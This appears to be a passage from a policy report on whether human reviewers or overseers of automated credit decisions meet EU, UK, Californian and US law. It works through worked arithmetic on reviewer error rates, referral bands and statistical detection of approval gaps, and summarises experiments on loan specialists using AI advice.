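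An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but CK received nothing more. The court that had to enforce the ruling appointed an expert to list what the agency had to disclose to her. His list included the data on her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

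The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, the firm might tell Dana, "Without the unpaid phone bill, your score would have been 642 and we would have approved the loan," which would show her what to dispute.

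A firm that considers the information a trade secret must still disclose it to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

Authorities have also fined lenders for poor explanations. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a man with a good credit score and a high regular income, and the bank answered his questions with general remarks about scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar credit card case. Neither firm had pretended that a person made the decision. A firm with a nominal reviewer is harder to catch, since its applicants have little reason to suspect that the decision was automated.

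### The new right in consumer credit

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), closes much of this loophole. Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This wording drops the word "solely", so applicants still have the right even if the lender adds a clerk or a careful and experienced reviewer.

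Human intervention here means that the consumer can:

- get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- put her own point of view to the lender;
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell consumers about this right. If it refuses an application, it must inform the applicant without delay and refer her to debt advice where relevant. If the refusal involved automated processing, it must also explain that she can have a human assessment and how to contest the decision. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's text (2023), a lender that refuses someone because of a database should also tell her which database and what kinds of data it took into account. Dana could then raise her phone bill with the correct credit bureau.

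Article 18 leaves some points to national law or the courts. It sets no standard for the reviewer's training and no minimum time for the review, and it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who confirmed the refusal. A reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. Human review is required only on request, so a lender can comply while leaving every first decision to software.

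Member states had to adopt laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2023). Many missed the first deadline, and on 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states two months to finish, Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reported. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) warned Spanish borrowers that the new guarantees were not yet in force. In Austria, by contrast, a new Consumer Credit Act puts the directive into effect from 20 November 2026, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

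A directive binds governments, and a consumer generally cannot enforce it against a private lender until her country has passed its own law. An applicant in a country that is late in doing so may therefore have to rely on the GDPR, which needs no national law, and go back to arguing about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

### Who oversees the model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, which creates duties that apply whether or not an applicant complains. Only systems for detecting fraud are exempt. Providers of some other high-risk systems can avoid this classification by showing that the system has no material influence on the decision. Providers of credit scoring systems cannot, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a simple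 hand-made scorecard may fall outside it.

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Later sections review the evidence on this bias.

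Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The lender must also monitor the system and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before first using a credit-scoring system, the lender must assess the possible effects on people's fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight in that assessment.

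None of this requires a person to look at each application. The lender could refuse Dana automatically and still comply, provided that qualified people were watching the system and could step in. In this report's terms, the Act requires a human on the loop who can move into the loop. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision with serious adverse effects on them, unless other EU law already does.

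For credit scoring, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed on fixed dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the amendments have been in force since July.

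Even then, a model that was already in service comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders often retrain their models, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change. A lender that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to keep using an old model.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

The Omnibus also includes changes to the GDPR that are not yet law. The Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. This would settle the argument about "necessary" in the lender's favour and give lenders less reason to use a nominal reviewer.

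EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have shared some of its doubts. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it no longer appeared to include the change to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen writes that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and any line of the text can still change until Parliament and the Council agree. For now, lenders must follow the current Article 22.

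### The UK and California

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A lender may now let software alone make significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including the lender's own legitimate interests. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell the applicant about an automated decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

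The UK Act replaces the word "solely" with a test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations that say which kinds of involvement qualify. British courts may take into account the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU, but they do not have to follow it. It is therefore unclear whether a British credit agency's score can itself be a decision.

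California has gone into more detail. Under rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency that took effect in January 2026, a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" if it relies on a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's work counts as involvement only if that person:

1. knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
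3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the CJEU's idea of drawing strongly on a score. The agency dropped this provision in 2025, so a Californian business with a competent reviewer is outside the rules, however much weight the reviewer gives to the score.

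Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand and generally either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main privacy law for financial firms. That includes most of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan, so the clearest definition of human involvement will seldom apply to consumer credit.

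| Test | What the person must have or do | What follows if the person falls short |
|---|---|---|
| EU authorities' guidelines on Article 22 | Authority, competence, all relevant data, actual influence | The lender needs an exception and must offer safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | The lender may usually go ahead but must offer safeguards |
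| California's rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other relevant information, authority | The business must give notice and an opt-out or a human appeal |

None of these tests sets a minimum review time, but a reviewer cannot analyse a file without time to open it.

### Reasons without a reviewer in US credit law

Federal credit law in the US has long required lenders to explain refusals instead. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough, but "length of employment" is, if that was in fact what counted against her.

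Neither the Act nor Regulation B requires a person to make or review the decision. Regulation B even lets a lender use age to predict repayment in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age doesn't count against older applicants, while a loan officer deciding by judgement has less freedom to consider it. American applicants get reasons for a refusal whether or not it was automated, whereas Europeans get an explanation under Article 22 only if it was. A US lender therefore gains nothing from adding a nominal reviewer. But if Dana lived in Ohio and learned from her notice that she was refused because of an unpaid bill, federal credit law would let her correct the bureau's record without obliging the lender to reconsider her application.

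US law used to put more pressure on overseers than on reviewers. Since 1977 Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its disparate impact. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to compare approval rates and look for less harmful rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed removing the test.

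The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), it adopted the proposal unchanged after roughly 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. Disparate treatment remains illegal, and lenders must still give reasons.

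The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they could still find that ECOA covers disparate impact.

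Other laws give lenders a reason to keep testing for disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and states have their own rules. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. A national lender that stopped testing because of the CFPB's rule would be taking a risk.

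### A clerk and 300 refusals

Suppose the invented lender employs a clerk to confirm refusals. She handles 300 in a 7.5-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. Her screen shows an application number, a score and the word "Refuse?". She is allowed to answer no, but she has no basis for doing so because she cannot open the file.

| Law | Does her click count as human involvement? | What is unsettled |
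|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not: she has no relevant data beyond the score and no real influence | How much more she would need to do |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | It makes no difference, because the applicant can ask for human intervention anyway | Whether the same clerk could carry out the review |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | She could not serve as the lender's overseer, but the Act does not require anyone to confirm each refusal | How authorities will judge oversight from December 2027 |
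| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, since profiling produces the whole result | What "meaningful" requires, unless ministers define it |
| California's rules | No, because she analyses nothing except the score | Little, but the rules rarely reach consumer loans |
| US federal credit law | It makes no difference, because the law requires reasons and not a reviewer | Nothing on this point |

The clerk is an easy case in the EU, whether the score comes from an agency or from the lender's own model. If an agency supplies the score, it already counts as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment before she sees it. If the lender calculates it, the same firm knows the logic and owes the explanation, so a court might not need to treat the score as a separate decision. It could instead find that the clerk's involvement was only token.

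The law is less clear when a clerk has the whole file, proper training, the authority to approve and ten minutes for each application. Suppose she works conscientiously but still upholds 98 of every 100 refusals, perhaps because the model is usually right. Her involvement looks meaningful under the authorities' guidelines, which focus on what she is able to do and what she considers. But an insufficient score still leads to refusal in almost all cases, and that fact was decisive in the SCHUFA judgment. If the score came from an agency, the agency might be making an automated decision even though a person had read the applicant's file carefully. The CJEU has not set a percentage that lenders or agencies could use to tell whether a decision counts as automated.

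## What can each arrangement catch in practice?

A reviewer who has the whole file, proper training and ten minutes for each application may satisfy the law and still make a lender's decisions worse. Whether she does depends on how often the model is wrong, how often she notices, and how often she reverses a correct decision. An overseer can't distinguish a fault that affects a small share of applicants from chance until the lender has processed a great many applications.

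Another invented lender, smaller than Dana's, illustrates both arrangements with numbers. It receives 100,000 applications a year, and none of its figures come from measurements of real reviewers.

| | Reviewer in the loop | Overseer on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of attention | One application | Thousands of applications, or the rule that decides them |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Before launch, or once enough decisions have accumulated to show a pattern |
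| Information | The applicant's documents, explanations and score | Approval rates, overrides, defaults and data faults across groups |
| Power to act | Correct an entry, approve or refuse | Change the model, cut-off or referral band, or pause the system |
| Reversibility | Can stop an error before it does harm | Can protect later applicants, but earlier refusals and payments have already taken effect |
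| Workload | Grows with every case the lender refers | Depends mostly on how many models and groups there are to watch |

Reviewers have a particular advantage with wrongful refusals because they can catch them while the file is open. A lender may learn from missed payments a year later that it should have refused an applicant, but it gets no such evidence about someone it wrongly refused, because there is no loan to watch. An overseer therefore needs an indirect method, such as running a second model on the same applicants and looking at where the two models disagree. The FSB's June draft recommends such benchmarking when a firm has too few actual outcomes to test a model against, and says it works best if the second model uses different data or methods.

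### When review adds more errors than it removes

An error here means a decision that the lender would have made differently with correct and complete information about the applicant. A loan can default without its approval having been an error. At Dana's lender, six in a hundred borrowers at the cut-off default, but the lender's policy is to approve all hundred.

Three rates determine what review does to the number of errors:

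- e is the share of applications that the model gets wrong;
- s is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and put right;
- f is the share of the model's correct results that reviewers wrongly reverse.

The errors that remain after review are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a model decides 100,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers examine every application, catching 40% of the model's errors but wrongly reversing 3% of its correct decisions. They fix 2,000 of the 5,000 errors, leaving 3,000, and introduce 2,850 new ones. The lender ends up with 5,850 errors instead of 5,000.

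These reviewers reverse only 3 of every 100 correct results, but they see 19 correct results for every wrong one, so they introduce more errors than they fix. Review reduces errors only if es, the share of all results that reviewers rightly correct, is greater than (1 − e)f, the share they wrongly reverse. For this lender, reviewers would have to reverse fewer than about 2.1% of correct results (0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95).

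A better model makes the condition harder to meet. If retraining cuts the model's error rate to 2%, reviewers who still catch 40% of errors can reverse only about 0.8% of correct results before they add more errors than they remove. If a lender improves its model without changing its review procedure, reviews that used to reduce total errors could therefore start to increase them.

This calculation counts every error as equally bad and treats review as free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds costs to a similar calculation for software that reads financial documents. Suppose the software has probability q of reading a field correctly, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a field still has probability r of being wrong after review. Accepting the field at once has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it has an expected cost of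 c + rL. Review is cheaper only if:

q < 1 − r − c/L

The same rule applies to loan decisions. When reviewers examine everything at the invented lender, q is 95% and r is 5.85%. The right-hand side can't exceed 94.15%, so review isn't worthwhile even if the reviewers work for free. The rule also implies that no single confidence threshold suits every case. A lender might sensibly refer a doubtful €50,000 loan to a reviewer but let the software decide an equally doubtful €500 overdraft, because a mistake on the loan costs far more.

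### Choosing which cases to refer

The lender does better by sending reviewers only the cases that the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the lender can pick out 10,000 applications in which the model's error rate is 20%. They contain 2,000 of the 5,000 errors. Reviewers with the same rates as before catch 800 of those 2,000 errors and wrongly reverse 240 of the 8,000 correct results.

| | No review | Review all 100,000 | Refer 10,000 |
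|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers remove | 0 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 0 | 2,850 | 240 |
| Errors at the end | 5,000 | 5,850 | 4,440 |

At an assumed €10 a review, this referral policy pays for itself if an average error costs more than about €180.

The other 90,000 applications contain 3,000 errors, a rate of 3.3%. Reviewing those as well would remove 1,200 errors and add 2,610. With these values of s and f, review reduces errors only where the model's error rate is above f ÷ (s + f), or about 7%. The lender should not refer cases below that rate, even if it has reviewers to spare.

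Reviewers may also find the referred cases harder than the rest, so the lender shouldn't assume that they will catch the same share of errors (s) or reverse the same share of correct results (f). Even so, if reviewers catch 40% of the errors in this band, they could reverse up to 10% of the correct results before doing more harm than good.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses the same design in general form. The system decides cases automatically below a lower threshold and above an upper one, and sends the rest to people. If p is the probability that the right answer is yes, the automatic decision is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. To maximise the number of correct decisions, a firm that can review only a limited number of cases should therefore choose those where p is closest to 50%.

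Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 cases and found that the benefit of further review shrank once people had reviewed a moderate share of the uncertain cases. For their company's record-matching system, they estimated that having people review fewer than 3% of cases would give an F1 score above 0.985 out of 1 (F1 penalises both false matches and missed ones). They had no verified answers for those records, so the estimate relies on the model's probabilities being accurate.

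It also relies on reviewers never making mistakes, as do their simulations. Under that assumption, too much review only wastes reviewers' time. At the invented lender, reviewers reverse 3% of correct results, so too much review also makes decisions worse.

A lender that copies this design has to be careful about which probability of default it treats as doubtful. Dana's lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 6%, so an applicant with a 50% chance is an easy refusal. The doubtful cases are applicants close to the cut-off, like Dana, who scored 612 when the cut-off was 620.

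Entropy, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, can mislead a lender because it is highest when default and repayment are equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, an entropy above 0.7 corresponds to a chance of default between about 19% and 81%. If Dana's lender, which has a 6% cut-off, referred everyone in that range, its reviewers would see only applications far too risky to approve and would never see hers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy in a study of consumer credit, but its hypothetical model predicts the more likely outcome, so its cut-off is 50%. A lender with a 6% cut-off has to centre its referral band on 6% instead.

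A lender can use its own data errors to decide how wide to make the band. An outdated phone bill lowered Dana's score by 30 points, but her lender's band starts only 20 points below the cut-off. An applicant who scored 595 because of the same mistake should have scored 625, which is above the cut-off, yet the software refuses him without review. If mistakes of that size are common, the band should start at 590.

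Referral can also affect groups unequally. Sargeant and colleagues point out that models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little lending history in the data. Those applicants go to a reviewer more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a lender might have to justify even a neutral uncertainty threshold if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to consider less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the model's probabilities to match actual outcomes.

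Lenders can also choose whether to show the reviewer the model's prediction in uncertain cases. Hiding it forces her to form her own view but deprives her of whatever information it contains. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show the prediction with a yellow warning flag, partly because every applicant then goes through the same kind of process. Their argument is legal, and they leave open whether the flag improves decisions. A reviewer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved.

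### How long an overseer needs to see a gap

Suppose a credit bureau changes how it records a type of phone contract, and old paid bills start to appear as unpaid. The contract is popular with one group, which makes up 10% of the invented lender's applicants. Before the change, the lender approved 60% of both this group and everyone else. After it, the lender approves only 55% of the group.

An overseer who compares approval rates has to tell this fall from ordinary variation. She decides to accept a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, known as the significance level. She also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size, known as the power of the test. Zarathu's *2 sided equality* sets out a standard formula, taken from a textbook on clinical trials, for the number of cases she needs from the smaller group:

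n = [p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)]²

Here p₁ is the approval rate of the other applicants, p₂ is the group's approval rate, and k is the number of other applicants for each member of the group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With rates of 60% and 55% and nine other applicants for each member of the group:

n = [0.24/9 + 0.2475] × [2.80 ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 860

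The group supplies one application in ten, so the overseer has to wait for about 8,600 in all, which takes this lender roughly a month. By then it has wrongly refused about 43 members of the group, 5% of the 860. Other groups and other faults give different waits:

| Group's share of applicants | Approval rate falls from 60% to | Applications needed from the group | Applications needed in all | Time | Wrongful refusals by then |
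|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 220 | 2,200 | 8 days | 22 |
| 10% | 55% | 860 | 8,600 | A month | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 5,300 | 53,000 | Over six months | 106 |
| 2% | 55% | 790 | 39,600 | Almost five months | 40 |

A milder fault harms fewer people each week but more in total before anyone can detect it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications the overseer needs to detect it, so about twice as many people are wrongly refused in the meantime. Detection also takes longer for smaller groups. The overseer needs nearly as many applications from a group that makes up 2% of applicants as from one that makes up 10%, and they arrive at a fifth of the rate.

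An overseer can easily plan for too large a gap. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the most common error in comparisons of this kind is to assume a larger effect than the evidence supports. If the lender's overseer expects faults to cause a ten-point fall for the group and tests after 2,200 applications, she has only about a 30% chance of noticing a five-point fall.

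Testing more often doesn't solve the problem by itself, because every test can produce a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for checking a model continuously. In outline, the auditor starts with one imaginary euro and bets, as each new result comes in, that the model treats the groups differently. If it treats them alike, the bets are at best fair, and she has no more than a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. She can therefore raise the alarm as soon as she reaches €20, however often she has checked. A severe fault would tend to show up early, before an end-of-month test could detect it.

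Some groups are too small for any statistical test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits, which matter when a lender looks at combinations such as women over 60 from one ethnic minority. If a lender refuses 40% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least eight refusals before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90%, even a group in which it refused everyone would need at least 35 members. Below that size, an overseer who finds no significant gap has learned almost nothing about how the lender treats the group, and someone would have to read the files to find out.

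### The same fault, one file at a time

A reviewer at the hypothetical lender would probably not notice the bureau's fault. Suppose she reads 600 randomly chosen files a month, 60 of them from the affected group. On average, those 60 would include 24 refusals at the old approval rate and 27 with the fault.

She can't recognise a gap from three extra refusals, because chance would give her 27 or more refusals in about one normal month in four. At 60 files a month, she would need more than 14 months to see the 860 files that the overseer's test requires, and she would have to keep a tally, which isn't her job. The three files don't look unusual either, since each shows an unpaid bill and a refusal that follows the lender's policy.

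But if she asks one of the three applicants about the bill and he sends a receipt, she can correct his record and approve his loan within the hour, without knowing that anyone else has the same problem.

The overseer has the opposite problem. After 860 applications from the group, she sees 387 refusals instead of the expected 344. She can conclude that the lender probably refused about 43 people by mistake, but she can't tell from the approval rates which of the 387 they are. If she traces the fault to the bureau and obtains corrected records, the lender can rerun the 387 applications and invite back the people it wrongly refused, though some may have borrowed elsewhere by then.

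Restoring the approval rate would not be enough. If the overseer relaxed the rule on length of employment until the group's rate returned to 60%, the gap would close, but the lender would approve a different set of people and still refuse those with paid phone bills in their records.

Many errors do not share a common cause. Suppose the bureau has confused Dana with someone of the same name. Her wrongful refusal lowers this lender's yearly approval rate by 0.001 percentage points, a change no dashboard will detect. She needs someone who can look at her documents, either a reviewer before the decision or a staff member who handles her appeal.

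### How German lenders combine the two

Most evidence on how lenders divide this work in practice comes from describing their procedures. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included representatives of SCHUFA and BaFin as well as debt counsellors. The procedure they describe runs roughly as follows:

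1. The bank's managers decide the lending rules, and IT staff build them into the system.
2. A customer applies online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help enter the details.
3. The system combines the bank's own data, such as income and account history, with a score from a credit agency. It then shows a green, yellow or red light.
4. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should refuse it. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.
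5. Internal auditors, and outside ones such as BaFin and the European Central Bank, periodically check the products and procedures.

The yellow light is a referral band that puts the risk analyst in the loop. Managers and auditors are on the loop through design and later review. Front-desk advisers are harder to place. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin research institute that ran the study, reports that they talk to the customer and see the score but have no authority to decide clear cases.

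Some of the interviewees' best examples of human judgement did not involve the yellow light. One banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. Their details did not fit the system, and a colleague suggested processing the whole application by hand. Another described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system would record no income and refuse him every time.

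A band around the cut-off would miss the man with severance pay, because his score isn't close to the cut-off. He would be among the invented lender's 3,000 errors outside the band. An adviser who talks to the customer and has permission to bypass the system can catch such a case. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose it as a separate role for people in the loop.

Online applicants may have no such adviser. One banking expert complained that application forms have no free-text field, so customers whose circumstances don't fit the boxes can't explain them. Züger and colleagues suggest that applicants then become the human in the loop, since the decision depends on how well they fill in the form. A lender could let applicants request a review regardless of their score, for example by ticking a box for "my income is about to change".

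Staff can also use their freedom against the customer. An adviser described putting forward a business customer who seemed sound. A colleague objected that the bank had once had a default in the same industry. If the objection was unfounded, a refusal would count towards f, the share of correct results that people wrongly reverse.

The study can't establish whether German staff help more good applications than they harm, because Züger and colleagues collected accounts of the process rather than measuring loan outcomes, and many interviewees were describing the value of their own profession. But it does show how the two arrangements can fail to connect. Some staff who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. HIIG reports that no person or institution had a complete overview of the process.

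Suppose analysts at such a bank manually approve applicants on parental leave every week. The system will keep refusing parents on leave who apply online unless someone counts the manual approvals and reports them to the managers who set the rules. Züger and colleagues recommend appointing someone to oversee the whole process and share what each part of the bank learns. That person could use the analysts' repeated corrections to get the rules changed.

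### Why volume and agents push people onto the loop

Referring applications to analysts is useful only while there are enough analysts to review them. If the hypothetical lender's volume doubles to 200,000 applications a year, its reviewers receive 20,000 referrals instead of 10,000. The overseer still needs 8,600 applications to detect a five-point fall, but she gets them in about 16 days instead of 31. Growth makes review more expensive and monitoring faster, which gives the lender a reason to narrow the referral band and rely more on the overseer. However, it doesn't reduce the 43 wrongful refusals, because their number depends on how many applications the test needs, not on how quickly the applications arrive.

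AI agents add to this pressure. Suppose an agent prepares each application in 20 steps, such as reading a payslip, looking up the employer and adding up debts. At 100,000 applications a year, that makes two million steps, too many for people to approve one by one. If each step independently has a 1 in 200 chance of going wrong, nearly one application in ten will contain at least one error.

So many errors would strengthen the case for reviewing every file. Reviewers who reverse 3% of correct results would do more good than harm if they caught more than about 29% of the errors. But they may catch fewer than that if they see only the finished application, which may not show that a payslip was misread.

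The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that some banks and insurers raised the same difficulty at three meetings in late 2025. They said that checking how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was becoming unworkable for complex AI, and they argued for putting more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. These firms pay for the reviewers and validators, so they have an interest in cheaper oversight, but the arithmetic supports at least part of their case.

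In February 2026, members of a consortium that advises on AI in UK finance warned that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). One member said that errors might become hard to detect and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. At the invented lender, this would mean tracking how often the agent's reading of a payslip disagrees with the applicant's bank statement. An overseer might then find a faulty payslip reader within a day, long before it produced a visible gap in approvals.

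With two million steps a year, software has to do much of that monitoring. In its June draft, the FSB accepts that AI may need to monitor agents, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. Singapore's SAFR framework (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime; Rahmat Lim, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026) also concerns checks made while the agent is working.

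Once the monitoring finds a fault, someone has to act on it. Members of the UK consortium discussed circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, but some worried that a kill switch could also halt something essential, such as payments. A lender faces a smaller version of this problem. If the invented lender's overseer stops all automatic decisions, its reviewers have to handle 100,000 applications a year instead of 10,000. Unless the lender has kept enough trained people to take over, she may hesitate to stop them, or applicants may wait for weeks after she does.

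## Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but in most experiments they also reject a good deal of correct advice. The previous section's invented reviewers caught 40% of the model's errors and wrongly reversed 3% of its correct results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives enough data to calculate the same two rates for real people, who received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%, so they caught about 39% of the AI's errors and reversed about 28% of its correct results. They were wrong in about 36% of trials, compared with 25% if they had always followed the AI.

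The invented catch rate therefore looks realistic, but the 3% looks optimistic. Automation bias explains only the errors that people let through. People can also give a machine's output too little weight, which is sometimes called automation neglect. A lender can lose as much from neglect as from automation bias, but the EU's AI Act mentions only the bias.

### Loan specialists beside a better model

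*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The files showed the loan amount, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three outside credit scores. Specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or refusing someone who had not. They judged some applications without help and others after seeing the output of an AI trained on 300,000 past applicants.

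| How the decision was made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 66% |
| Specialist with the application only | 68% |
| Specialist who also sees the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment | 70% |
| Specialist who also sees whether that estimate is above 50% | 74% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The difference between 68% and 70% could be chance. Experienced professionals benefited very little from seeing a good score, and they made 30 errors per 100 decisions, while the AI alone would have made 18.

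A cruder signal helped more because it hid the exact estimate. If the AI puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 58%, approval is the better bet here, but a specialist with doubts about the file may see 58% as weak support and refuse. If her screen shows only that the estimate is above 50%, she can't tell 58% from 95%, so she is more likely to approve. The threshold has to match the lender's policy, though. Signals set at 30% and 70% left specialists about as accurate as they were with no AI. Dana's lender, which limits default risk to 6%, would need a threshold of 94%.

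The yes/no signal seems to work mainly by bringing people's decisions closer to the AI's, which doesn't help them catch its mistakes. It still improved accuracy in this experiment because the AI had all the information in the specialists' files, and the specialists had no other information.

Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, with 370 measured effects. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, as lending does. Combining the two tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. Many of the AI systems in those experiments are now out of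 date, but with better models, the AI is more often the better of the two.

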